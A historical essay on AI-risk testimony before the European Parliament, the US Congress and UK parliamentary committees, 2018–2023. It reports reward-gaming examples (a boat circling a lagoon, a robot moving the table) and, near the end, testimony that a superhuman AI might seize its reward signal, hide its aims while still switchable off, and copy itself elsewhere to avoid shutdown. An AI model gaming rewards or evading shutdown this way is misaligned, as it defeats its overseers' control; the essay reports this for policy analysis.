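The ban on consciousness research was the most unusual of these. Metzinger feared that conscious machines might suffer, and that copying them could multiply the suffering enormously. They would have no legal status and nobody to represent them. Bostrom later raised the same subject with British parliamentarians. Metzinger acknowledged that nobody knows what makes a system conscious, and asked for more research on the question. Without an answer, officials could not easily tell which projects "risked" creating consciousness, and a broad ban might cover a great deal of ordinary AI research.

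He also asked when it would be rational to abandon a line of AI research, and gave the example of rapidly self-improving systems that were not reliably aligned with human values. He pointed to influenza researchers, who had voluntarily paused experiments that made viruses more dangerous. He proposed a code of conduct for researchers and more training in ethics, but none of his recommendations dealt specifically with self-improving systems.

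Metzinger thought that incentives made it very unlikely that countries would cooperate on safety. Häggström (2024), in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink*, later saw a danger in this kind of pessimism. People who believe that nobody else will hold back have less reason to hold back themselves, so the belief can be partly self-fulfilling. That seems right, although a treaty that relied on trust alone would not last long.

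In 2018 the European Commission appointed Metzinger and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and FLI, to its expert group on AI. The group published voluntary ethics guidelines in April 2019, which Metzinger publicly called "ethics washing".

### What Parliament did with the debate

Giménez Barbat had arranged a more balanced debate than the Lords heard, but her foreword to the essays was one-sided. She wrote that politicians must not be tempted to legislate on problems that don't exist. She described the fear that a superintelligence would inevitably turn on humanity as exaggerated, and took her explanation from Bentley. She cited Häggström, one of the four authors, only for an estimate of AI's economic value, and the figure in the Spanish edition does not match the one in his essay. The foreword does not mention that most of his essay argues that the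 danger is real.

Philip Boucher, the official who edited the collection, was more even-handed, writing in his introduction that no discipline had a monopoly on wisdom and that there should be room for further debate. Pinker praised the essays in a cover quotation as the work of true experts, though one essay includes several pages rebutting him.

STOA's later work treated these risks as less credible. In *Why artificial intelligence matters*, a briefing for Parliament, Boucher (2019) contrasted AI that helps to diagnose cancer with self-replicating robots that might have extreme effects "centuries from now". He called the robots "a speculated and unlikely future". Häggström had not written about self-replicating robots, and the survey he cited for Parliament put human-level AI around the middle of this century. A longer STOA study, Boucher's *Artificial intelligence* (2020), covered both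 current and "speculative" techniques.

The Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 took an approach closer to Bentley's. It regulated systems mainly by their purpose, with the strictest duties for uses such as medical devices and hiring. It was therefore unclear how to treat a system with no single purpose. FLI asked legislators to cover general-purpose systems as well, which they could do without deciding whether superintelligence was possible. The final Act, adopted in 2024, includes duties for the makers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful.

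## OpenAI, Anthropic and Oxford researchers before Congress and US commissions, 2018–2022

Congress began hearing regularly from OpenAI while the European Commission was choosing its expert group on AI. The company's usual witness was Jack Clark, who had been a technology journalist for about eight years. He testified to House committees once in April 2018 and twice in June 2019, then to a Senate subcommittee in 2022 for Anthropic, which he co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Greg Brockman, who had testified to the Senate in 2016, returned to Congress once, in June 2018, and spoke more openly about AGI than before. Both men mostly asked the government to measure AI, and neither asked Congress to restrict research.

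### Clark's "measurement moonshot", April 2018

On 18 April 2018 Clark testified to a House Oversight subcommittee led by Will Hurd, a Texas Republican. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) concentrated on harms that were already possible or nearly so, such as faking a video of a politician, using AI to improve old hacking methods, or turning a cleaning robot into a bomb carrier. Clark wanted researchers and officials to agree on norms for responsible work, and the government to fund more doctoral students. The testimony mentioned AGI only at the end, in a copy of OpenAI's new charter.

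Clark's third request was for better measurement of AI. Companies kept the performance of their self-driving cars secret, nobody had standard tests for robots, and governments knew little about where people were using AI. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the government's measurement of AI, and that Congress consider reviving its Office of Technology Assessment, which had written more than 700 reports before it closed in 1995. He told the members that they needed a "measurement moonshot" (House Oversight Committee, *Game Changers* transcript, 2018). When Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, asked how worried people should be about AI in cyberattacks, Clark said that measurement could provide early warning and let officials make rules before anyone was hurt.

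This partly answered Musk's complaint that regulators always act too late. But an early warning is useful only if somebody has the power to act on it, and Clark did not say who that would be.

Darrell Issa, a California Republican, asked whether the Commerce Department needed authority to control exports of AI, as it did for satellites and nuclear technology. Clark called this a question of "existential importance to, basically, the world", but thought export controls would not really work. He said AI ran on consumer hardware and used mathematics people could learn in high school. He preferred to develop shared norms and track what the technology could do.

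He was right about much of the AI of 2018, but the most advanced systems already needed far more than consumer hardware. Two months later, Brockman told another committee that OpenAI's latest result had taken around 10,000 machines. Governments can restrict chip sales on that scale, and Shahar Avin made a similar argument to British parliamentarians. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

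Hurd asked how the government would pick the winner of a contest to reduce Medicare overpayments. Clark explained that an AI system has an "objective function", or goal, and that people who choose the wrong goal will "mindlessly work towards that". This was close to Russell's argument about a slightly wrong objective. Clark then suggested rewarding whoever most reduced the time a person took to get through the system. He couldn't think of anything too bad that would happen, though he advised checking first. However, a program could save a lot of time by rejecting people without reading their claims. Clark did not mention how much worse such a mistake might be in a more powerful system.

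Issa came closer to Bostrom's concern by playing a recording of the scene from *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which an astronaut shuts down the computer HAL 9000. He pointed out that HAL could hold a conversation but didn't have to answer honestly. He wanted algorithms that people could question and diagnose, because judging them only by their results was "not acceptable", but he then asked about privacy standards for health data.

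Another witness, Terah Lyons, ran the Partnership on AI and had worked on the 2016 White House consultation. She told Hurd that researchers' next big milestone was a system that could handle more general tasks, and that it was "probably decades" away, though she added that the panel might all give different answers. When Hurd asked what the obstacles were, she said she wasn't the best person to answer. He then turned to bias without asking Clark, whose employer was trying to build such a system.

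Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity researcher at Harvard, gave the most direct warning about safety. He said the danger was usually subtler than in *The Terminator*, "though the risk is still quite severe", and that researchers had barely begun to study it.

### Brockman and the timing of AGI, June 2018

Two House Science subcommittees held a joint hearing on 26 June 2018 that was partly about AGI. According to the House Science Committee's *Hearing Charter* (2018), members would learn how narrow and general intelligence differ and examine research towards AGI. Earlier committees had usually come to the subject through a film or a remark by Musk.

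Barbara Comstock, the Virginia Republican who opened the session, quoted Musk too. She said AGI was decades away and that losing control of machines sounded "farfetched", though scientists were discussing it. Her constituents were more concerned about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs.

Brockman, in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This avoided the question of consciousness that had confused the Lords. He thought AGI might come sooner than most people expected, mainly because of how quickly developers were increasing the computing power they used for training:

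growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ months per doubling)

OpenAI had found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, growing about 300,000-fold in a little over five years. Moore's law, under which computing power doubles every 18 months, would have produced a 12-fold increase. Brockman asked the members to imagine a phone battery that had gone from lasting a day to lasting 800 years. After five more years of such growth, it would last 100 million years.

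He wrote that this might not be enough to produce AGI without a breakthrough in algorithms or hardware, and that it was unwise to be too confident either way. In person he said that "we can't confidently rule it out". The evidence supported that modest conclusion but not a date for AGI, because nobody knew how much computing power it would need. The growth also came partly from running many computers at once, which is expensive, and Clark acknowledged the next year that economic limits could change the trend.

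Brockman did not give Congress a probability or a year, although his co-founder Ilya Sutskever had privately given Musk a rough forecast a year earlier. When a reporter asked Brockman the day before the hearing how far away human-level AI was, he replied that the question's framing "isn't quite right", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018).

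In his written statement, Brockman called rapid change the core danger because people might find themselves in a bad situation before they realised where they were heading. He asked how to avoid building systems that cause harm "in blind pursuit of a poorly-specified goal", and compared this to the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008. He wrote that nobody knew how hard it would be to make AGI follow its operators' values, so any project should leave enough time for safety, and that a military arms race would make that harder.

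He had told the Senate none of this in 2016. He still did not mention extinction or explain why a capable system might resist correction, though he had been much blunter about the stakes in his email to colleagues that January.

### The members' questions

Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, told the same hearing that general AI was unlikely "for decades if at all". According to the House Science Committee's transcript, Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, asked why the witnesses disagreed about timing. Two witnesses had disagreed in much the same way before MPs in 2016, but nobody had asked them to explain why.

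Brockman said he was relying on measured trends instead of intuition. Persons said many experts were mildly sceptical because real problems were so complex and because people had not defined or understood intelligence. His point about complexity was reasonable, but the lack of a definition matters less, because a company can build a machine that does most people's jobs without settling what intelligence is. Lipinski was short of time and moved on to employment.

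Bill Foster, another Illinois Democrat, partly supported Brockman from his own experience. He had used neural networks as a particle physicist in the 1990s and had recently tried Google's AI software during a government shutdown. He found that the algorithms had not changed much, but that the increase in computing power was "breathtaking". He also noted that the experts GAO consulted had given their opinions a year earlier.

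Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon missed the hearing because of a medical emergency, but the printed record includes his written statement. He expected general AI to emerge gradually as researchers combined better methods. One step would be transfer learning, which the White House had listed as a warning sign in 2016. Someone who can drive a car can soon manage a small truck, but engineers could not simply move a self-driving car's software into one. The software might misjudge distances because the camera was higher, and the truck would brake and turn differently. Carbonell listed "AI is impossible" among common myths and noted that people had begun to say the same about AGI.

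Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked whether the doomsday scenarios were a legitimate concern. Brockman said that thinking about AGI in 2018 was like thinking about the internet in the late 1950s. He said the internet's designers had forgotten security, people had spent decades trying to fix the results, and with AGI this might all happen much faster. He named malicious users, unsafe design and bad choices about who owned the technology as real risks. Persons advised members to be "clear-eyed" and not let science fiction guide them.

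Randy Weber, the Texas Republican who chaired the energy subcommittee, asked the three witnesses to answer yes or no on whether losing dominance in AI would put America in a bad position. All three said yes, including Brockman, who had written that a more adversarial climate would make a good outcome with AGI less likely. A country can try to stay ahead while avoiding a reckless race, but the witnesses could not explain how in a one-word answer.

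Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked whether the government needed a new agency for AI. Brockman said it didn't, because existing ones such as NIST and GAO could do the measuring. Musk, then still a co-chair of OpenAI, had asked the governors for a new agency only 11 months earlier. Brockman's request was much easier to grant, since Comstock had already announced a bill that day to renew NIST's authority, with a provision on AI. Brockman also hoped that if each government set up a measurement team, the teams would start discussing common standards, which might eventually help countries cooperate on AGI.

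Brockman gave his best illustration of misalignment after the hearing, in reply to a written question from Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, who had asked whether people would create an algorithm that overrides its data. Brockman described a simulated boat race in which OpenAI had trained a system to maximise its score. The designers assumed it would learn to finish quickly. Instead it found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, while it caught fire and crashed into other boats. Brockman explained that the system had not overridden anything, but had done what its designers rewarded rather than what they wanted.

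### Deepfakes and GPT-2, June 2019

A year later the House Intelligence Committee invited Clark to discuss deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. Adam Schiff, the California Democrat who chaired the committee, recalled in *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019) that during the 2016 election he had worried Russia would mix forged documents with the ones it had stolen. By the hearing on 13 June 2019 he had a newer example, a doctored video of the House speaker, Nancy Pelosi. The Register (2019) pointed out that nobody had used machine learning to make it.

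Clark (2019), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, told the committee about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had built as part of its research towards AGI. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in a text, but it had also learned to translate crudely, summarise articles and answer basic questions. It could also write plausible fake news. OpenAI worried that people would use it for propaganda, so it had released a small version in February and a larger one in May, and was sharing bigger models privately with researchers.

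Clark admitted that OpenAI did not know how to produce systematic evidence of the threat, or how to weigh it against the benefits of releasing the model. A company that cannot measure the danger of its own product has little basis for deciding when to release it. The admission strengthened his case for outside measurement.

He expected fakes to become cheaper and more convincing, and thought dealing with them would prepare society for other AI capabilities. He wanted officials to help develop standard ways to measure how good synthetic media was and how well people could detect it. He also asked for a permanent group inside government to assess AI in areas important to national security. He suspected large-scale regulation would be necessary later, but thought officials needed better information before they could respond quickly.

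Schiff was more interested in how the country should respond to an attack, and asked what response would be proportionate if Russia released a deepfake of Joe Biden, according to The Western Journal's *Here’s Why Pundits and Lawmakers Are Worried About So-Called Deepfake Videos*. Ferran and Gallagher (2019) reported that the experts had no easy solutions in *After manipulated Zuckerberg, Pelosi videos, lawmakers grasp for ‘deepfake’ answers*. Coverage focused on elections and fake videos, and GPT-2's link to AGI attracted little attention.

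### Whose harms come first?

Clark testified in the House again on 26 June 2019, before the full Science Committee, alongside two critics of the AI industry, Meredith Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini. Whittaker had co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies AI's effects on society, and had worked at Google for more than a decade. Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI. The hearing covered bias, work and health care, according to COSSA's *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications*.

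Whittaker thought the central problem was power. Only a few companies had enough data, computing power and skilled staff to build large AI systems, and they sold these systems to employers, police forces and other institutions that already had power over people. The people being assessed might never learn that AI had been used. She wanted governments and companies to stop using facial recognition in sensitive settings until adequate rules existed.

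In a 2018 study, Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru measured one of the harms by testing commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified less than 1% of light-skinned men, but the worst of them misclassified more than a third of dark-skinned women. A company could therefore sell a product as highly accurate even though it failed for many of the people it was used on.

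In his *Written Testimony* to the Science Committee, Clark (2019) cited Buolamwini's work and said that when a company calls its AI "good enough", people should ask for whom. He attributed some AI failures to the process people used to build a system, as when Google's photo software labelled a black man a gorilla, probably because of poor data and testing. He attributed others to the learning algorithm or the goal its designers gave it. He thought that failures of process were doing more damage at the time, but that failures of algorithms "may be significant in the long-term".

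Clark gave the committee several examples of the second kind. OpenAI had trained a simulated robot arm to move a hockey puck across a table, and the robot moved the whole table instead. A program playing a video game killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing on the second. These examples came from simulations, whereas Whittaker and Buolamwini could point to products that companies were already selling. But Clark warned that such weaknesses would grow as systems used more computing power, unless people found better algorithms and better ways to govern the companies that built them.

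The two concerns overlap because in both cases a company deploys a system that does something other than what people need, and outsiders cannot easily check it. Clark also used the example of recommendation engines, which may start showing people extremist material when a company sets them to maximise the time people spend watching videos. Requiring companies to study such effects would help with present harms and perhaps with later ones.

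The main difference was over what Congress should do. Clark wanted NIST to develop a "bias test suite" and check products on sale for harmful failures. He also wanted federal agencies to be more open about the AI they bought, and the government to run something like a weather service to forecast AI's progress. NIST's tests would help with the problem Buolamwini had measured, but much less with the one Whittaker raised. A government could still use a facial recognition system that works equally well on everyone to track its critics, unless someone had the power to forbid it.

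OpenAI's history also supported Whittaker's point about power. Clark had introduced it to the House as a non-profit in April 2018, but by the time he testified alongside her, it had created a for-profit arm. Brockman had already told Congress that universities could hardly compete with companies on salaries or computing power, though he presented this as a problem for research, not a reason to limit the companies.

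### Clark for Anthropic, September 2022

Clark returned to Congress on 29 September 2022 to testify at a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing on American leadership in new computing technologies. Senator John Hickenlooper, who had pressed Musk for specifics as governor of Colorado, chaired the subcommittee. Clark represented Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021 to work on AI safety while building its own models.

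He described AI systems as increasingly general and said that companies had pulled far ahead of universities in building them. He asked for more support for NIST's work on testing AI, and for a national research resource that would give academics the computing power to study large models. He presented both as ways to keep America competitive, which fit the hearing's subject. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, and members of Congress could then see for themselves that a single system could do many different tasks.

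In 2018 Brockman wanted governments to measure AI so that they would know how close AGI was. The next year Clark also asked them to test products for bias and to measure fake videos. This broader purpose made the proposal more useful to people who didn't think AGI was coming, and gave it a good chance of support from both parties. The proposal was also convenient for the laboratories because NIST, which is not a regulator, could publish a worrying test result but couldn't stop a company from selling the product.

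The request could still have been sincere. The governors' questions to Musk had shown that officials would need reliable tests before they could enforce a rule about dangerous AI. But a committee could grant everything Clark and Brockman asked for and still leave each company to decide whether its next system was safe to build.

### Questions about China, June 2019

On 7 June 2019, Jeffrey Ding and Helen Toner testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the risks of economic ties with China. Ding studied Chinese AI at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's new Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had previously worked for Open Philanthropy, the main funder of both centres.

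The commissioners wanted to know how capable China was in AI, and Ding thought that people exaggerated its strength. In a 2018 report for FHI, he had scored countries' potential in AI on factors such as hardware, data, research and companies, and China's score was about half that of the United States. He told the commission that China was not about to overtake the United States, which kept structural advantages in research and in the basic technologies that AI depends on. Toner also questioned some common claims about Chinese strength, including the idea that a large population gives China a decisive advantage in data.

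Neither of them had to mention superintelligence to say something relevant to it. If American officials overestimated China, they would have more reason to join the kind of race that Nate Soares had warned the White House about. Careful evidence of a rival's weaknesses could therefore reduce the pressure to race, though it could also encourage officials to try to increase their lead.

### The National Security Commission on AI

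Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. Three members, Eric Horvitz, Andrew Moore and Steve Chien, had testified with Brockman at the 2016 Senate hearing. Another, Jason Matheny, had worked at FHI and was the founding director of CSET.

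Matheny gave the researchers a more direct connection to the commission than a written submission could. Other safety advice the commissioners received is harder to trace because they did much of their early work in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued them, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that they had to open their meetings to the public. Even with better records, Matheny's influence would be hard to separate from that of Horvitz, who had his own long-standing interest in AI safety, or that of military officials who wanted reliable weapons.

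In its final report, published on 1 March 2021 and more than 700 pages long, the commission warned that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. The commissioners wanted to increase federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. They concentrated on systems that existed or that they expected soon, and treated more general AI chiefly as a goal for long-term research rather than as something that might escape human control. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but wanted humans to keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

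Safety researchers could find more to like in the chapter on whether people can justifiably trust AI systems. The commissioners recommended more research on making AI robust and reliable, and more testing before and after agencies deployed a system. They also wanted NIST to provide standards, performance metrics and tools for judging how much confidence a system deserved. Clark had suggested much the same role for NIST in 2018, but the commissioners could easily have reached the idea without him, because so many people inside and outside government were asking for better testing.

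## Inquiries into extreme risks, 2020–2022

The Covid-19 pandemic led officials to ask what else they had failed to plan for, a question that plainly covered the work of researchers who studied human extinction. In 2017 the British government had estimated that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people. Opening a debate in the House of Lords (2023), Lord Arbuthnot put the number of deaths since then at some 211,000. Researchers could now mention AI alongside solar storms and nuclear war without first having to persuade anyone that unlikely disasters deserved attention.

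Arbuthnot chaired the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, which the Lords appointed in October 2020. The committee was a friendly audience for the Cambridge researchers: Lord Rees, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), was a member, and Lord Browne declared that he was a visiting researcher there. Lord Clement-Jones, whose AI committee had called the real risks "mundane" in 2018, was also a member.

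### The session on technology, January 2021

On 13 January 2021 the committee questioned CSER's Simon Beard, Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce and John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*. According to the House of Lords transcript, Beard said he would "sound a bit like a doom-monger", then talked mostly about food supplies, electricity and hackers.

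Cave thought it was a mistake to list AI as a single risk, because it was a general technology like steam. A committee considering steam engines 200 years earlier, he said, might have worried about exploding boilers and missed the industrialisation of war and the rise of communism. He wanted officials to start from outcomes they hoped to avoid, such as civil unrest or the collapse of critical infrastructure, and ask how AI could make each one more likely.

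That is a good way to think about disinformation or unemployment. It works less well for the danger that worried Bostrom and Russell, which is closer to the exploding boiler because the technology itself goes wrong and people can't stop it. Cave did not discuss that possibility. He told the peers that the AI of the day was much closer to "big data" than to *The Terminator*.

Gorski called an AI trustworthy if it kept behaving as its developers expected, and pointed out that such a system could still be "reliably nefarious". She thought people discussed the fairness of AI a great deal but its safety too little.

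Only Thornhill, the journalist, mentioned existential risk from AI. He used it to show how much experts disagree, with Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks at opposite ends. Neither academic witness discussed it. Rees asked whether AI would help hackers more than defenders.

None of the four estimated how likely any disaster was, and Beard gave a reason to distrust such estimates. He said trained "superforecasters" could make very good predictions about 12 months ahead, but there was no real evidence that anyone predicted better than anyone else beyond that. He preferred to bring together people with very different knowledge and have them agree on priorities through a structured, public process.

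### Ord's submission

Two weeks later the committee received *Three lines of defence* by Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), who had recently written about existential risk for the UN. Ord addressed extreme risks that could cause an existential catastrophe, from which Britain could by definition never recover. He put the chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by unaligned AI at about one in ten. The figures came from his book *The Precipice*, and he called them "rough personal estimates" with which other experts would differ.

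The total roughly follows from the separate figures if the risks are independent:

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (the chances of avoiding each one, multiplied together)

Ord gave AI 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, unforeseen risks from human activity 1 in 30 and other such risks 1 in 50. He gave nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage 1 in 1,000 each. The formula then gives a total of about 18%, or about 9% without AI, so even a peer who dismissed the AI figure had good reason to take the rest of the submission seriously. But Ord did not explain in the submission how he arrived at the AI figure, the largest in his table, so the committee had to take it on trust.

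He proposed a system that large companies use to manage risk, with three "lines of defence":

- Eight small units inside government departments would manage particular risks from day to day. One of them, in the business department, would deal with AI.
- A deputy national security adviser for extreme risks would hold the departments to account, with an office of 11 people including the adviser.
- An independent institute outside government would audit the system and recommend improvements.

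The structure would cost £4.12 million a year, and Ord wanted another £4.14 million for the first projects. The AI unit would have only three officials, half as many as the one for biological threats, but AI would get more than half of the project money. Most of that would pay for specialists in government departments and a team of six to track AI's progress. He also wanted the government to give safety researchers free computing power, because universities could no longer afford the machines needed for the most advanced work.

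Ord asked the Ministry of Defence to promise not to put AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. He also wanted it to change its definition of an autonomous weapon, which required a machine to understand "higher-level intent". No weapon in development could do that, so the definition excluded all the weapons diplomats were debating in Geneva.

Ord illustrated misalignment with the example of an AI that is told to maximise the money in a bank account and might commit crimes to do so. He asked for research on how systems could learn complex goals, how to make them reliable in unfamiliar situations, how to understand their internal workings, and how to check them before they ran something like a power grid. He did not explain how the danger grows from bank fraud to human extinction, a step that would require a system capable of resisting the people trying to stop it.

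He also told the committee that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million, and that about 20 experts had expressed interest in working for the new bodies. This made the plan cheaper to try. It also meant that people from the community warning about these risks would help fund and staff the organisations judging how serious the risks were.

### CSER's submission

Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, writing for CSER, instead used "extreme risks" to cover both existential risks and global catastrophic risks, which could kill a tenth of humanity or, on a lower threshold, more than 10 million people.

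The submission described a focus on separate hazards as "dangerously simplistic". It analysed threats by which vital system they would damage, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or contain it. In a pandemic, for example, a disease attacks the human body, travels through transport networks and becomes a catastrophe if nobody identifies and contains it quickly enough. The same method could be applied to a misaligned AI, but the submission did not do so.

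Avin and colleagues mostly discussed AI as a problem of governance and arms control. They warned that competition might lead people to deploy unsafe technology, and suggested that Britain take an early lead in seeking international limits on military AI, especially around nuclear weapons. They gave no probability for an AI catastrophe. They asked for more regular horizon scanning across government, better auditing of technology companies, and a map of the international institutions that already dealt with each risk, but not for a new national body like the one Ord proposed.

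The two submissions were not entirely separate, since experts from both FHI and CSER had helped prepare Ord's costed recommendations, but they gave the peers a choice of method. Ord's list showed clearly what he thought mattered most, but it relied on numbers nobody could check. CSER avoided such numbers, but a minister with a limited budget could not tell from its submission whether to worry more about AI or the food supply.

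### What the Lords recommended

The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* on 3 December 2021, after receiving 99 written submissions and hearing 85 witnesses. The report defined an extreme risk as a high-impact event, whether global, national or regional, that would cause widespread damage to society and compromise the government's strategic objectives. This threshold was much lower than Ord's or CSER's. The committee's case studies included the volcanic ash cloud from Iceland in 2010 and a damaged English reservoir. The committee also took evidence on AI but did not make it a case study.

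The committee also criticised officials for basing their emergency planning on a secret document, the National Security Risk Assessment, which covered only the next two years. The government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, told the peers: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The criticism was very relevant to AI, because even the researchers most worried about superintelligence generally expected it to take longer than two years, so an official could follow the procedure perfectly and never consider it. Beard had made a similar complaint in January.

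The main proposal was an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer. It would audit the government's plans, set standards and commission research, with a permanent council of outside experts. The office combined much of what Ord had proposed to divide between an adviser and an institute. But the former minister Oliver Letwin and the statistician David Spiegelhalter had also asked for an independent body, and the peers quoted them, not Ord, just before the recommendation. The peers cited Beard and CSER on how to think about the future.

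The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning also wanted officials to rely less on forecasting particular disasters and more on general resilience, the ability to recover from whatever happens. The idea was attractive after the pandemic, and closer to CSER's thinking than to Ord's. Resilience helps much less with an existential risk, from which there is no recovery. If Bostrom is right that people may not get a second chance to control a superintelligence, they have to foresee the problem and prevent it.

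On 17 March 2022, ministers replied in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* that they agreed "with the spirit" of the report. This agreement did not commit them to any particular recommendation. The resilience framework they published that December created a head of resilience inside government, whereas the peers had wanted someone independent of it.

### The national resilience strategy

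The government had asked for evidence on that strategy in July 2021, while the Lords committee was still working. Its consultation paper acknowledged existential risks but said it might "not be practicable" for the government to plan for very unlikely ones. CSER's researchers replied on 27 September with *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021), which called this position untenable.

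They pointed out that the American and European space agencies plan for a large asteroid strike, although the chance of one this century may be only one in a million. They added that a risk can be small each year and large over a lifetime:

chance over *n* years = 1 − (1 − annual chance)^*n*

CSER used the example of nuclear war, for which some models put the annual chance as high as 1.17%. If that stayed constant for 77 years, a child born in 2021 would have a nearly 60% chance of living through one. The arithmetic is right, but the figure covers any nuclear war, including one that would not end civilisation. Ord, who counted only existential catastrophes, had put the risk from nuclear war at one in 1,000 over a century. CSER's example showed that officials should plan for nuclear war, which few of them would dispute, but it was weaker evidence about the more extreme risks in the argument.

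Maas and colleagues named unaligned AGI as an existential risk, which their colleagues had not done in evidence to the Lords. They could also quote the National AI Strategy, published five days earlier, in which the government said it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously and told its Office for AI to coordinate work on assessing it. On the day the strategy came out, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord in a speech at the UN.

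On AI, the researchers mainly asked the government to monitor what new systems could do and what harm existing ones were causing, so that progress would not take officials by surprise. They drew on a proposal that Jess Whittlestone of CSER had written with Jack Clark, who had asked Congress for much the same thing. They also recommended outside audits, teams of testers who try to make a system fail, and a way for companies to share accident reports.

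The consultation paper said that CSER and FHI would play an "important role" in monitoring existential risks and reporting changes in their likelihood. The researchers asked what kind of reports the government wanted and how it would respond to them. Ministers seemed to be relying on two university institutes for warnings without having decided who would act on them, and FHI closed less than three years later.

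### The American Act of 2022

In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had introduced it earlier that year. The act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess risks that could seriously set back human civilisation, and to plan how to protect the public. The risks include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and accidental or deliberate threats from emerging technologies.

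The last category is broad enough to include an AI that escapes human control. It is hard to say which researchers, if any, influenced the wording, because the senators did not hold a public call for evidence as the Lords did. The list resembles those of Ord and CSER, but many people were using similar lists by 2022, so the resemblance alone does not show their influence. The expert contribution is easier to see in 2024, when the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, carried out the first assessment for the department and included AI as one of six hazards.

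### The Commons hears about extinction

The Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the governance of AI on 20 October 2022 (UK Parliament, *Oral evidence transcript*, 2023), less than six weeks before ChatGPT came out. BCS (2022), the professional body for computing, based its submission of 25 November on its earlier response to the government's plans for regulation. Whittlestone, who had moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, co-wrote its submission, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, which argued that extreme risks might need rules that covered AI across different industries and anticipated problems.

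At their first public session, on 25 January 2023, the MPs heard from Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student there. Graham Stringer, who had apologised in 2016 for asking "the 'Terminator' question", was still on the committee. When he asked Osborne whether people should be frightened of AI, Osborne said only that rapid change would continue.

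Osborne was more forthcoming when Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked about bias. He told her about a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. More children began to fall in, and the dog kept rescuing them, until people discovered that it was pushing them in. He said an AI would also "ruthlessly" pursue the goals people gave it, even if those weren't what they meant.

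Tracey Crouch, a Conservative, then asked about the risks to people who use AI or encounter it in everyday life. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's transcript, Cohen replied that AI with superhuman abilities carried a different sort of risk, "which is that it could kill everyone". He explained that a dog trained with treats learns to do what its owner wants, but no longer has to if it finds the treat cupboard. A bear would probably take the treats by force. Developers train many AI systems in a similar way, with a signal in place of treats. A system much cleverer than people might seize control of the signal, then use all the energy it could get to protect that control, leaving none for people.

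Cohen explained in about a minute why a capable system might resist its operators, which Owen Cotton-Barratt had not explained to the same committee in 2016. The weak point in Cohen's explanation is the assumption that the system will pursue the signal itself. Training might instead leave it with some other goal that happened to earn the signal. That goal could be better or worse for people, so the outcome would be less certain than the story of the bear suggests.

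Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative who co-chaired the parliamentary group on AI, asked whether people could "just pull the plug". Cohen said that they could with any system that existed then, but that a much cleverer one would avoid raising suspicion while people could still switch it off, and might first copy itself to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this "an unrealistic scenario" and asked about testing instead. Cohen answered that tests would not help much against a catastrophic failure. His answer casts doubt on the hope, expressed by OpenAI's witnesses in Washington, that better measurement would give governments enough warning.

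Aaron Bell, another Conservative, had noticed the words "catastrophic" and "existential risk" in the witnesses' written evidence. He compared their fears to the idea that the particle accelerator at CERN might end the universe. Cohen said that closer study had ended academics' worries about CERN but not their worries about AI. That was true of some academics, but others, such as Brooks and Joanna Bryson, had studied AI and were not persuaded.

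Osborne, the senior witness, supported his student. He called the bleak scenario realistic, saying that a technology that captured what makes humans special could threaten people as people had threatened the dodo. He worried most about companies and countries racing each other, and said Google had announced that it would accept more risk in releasing AI because of competition from OpenAI.

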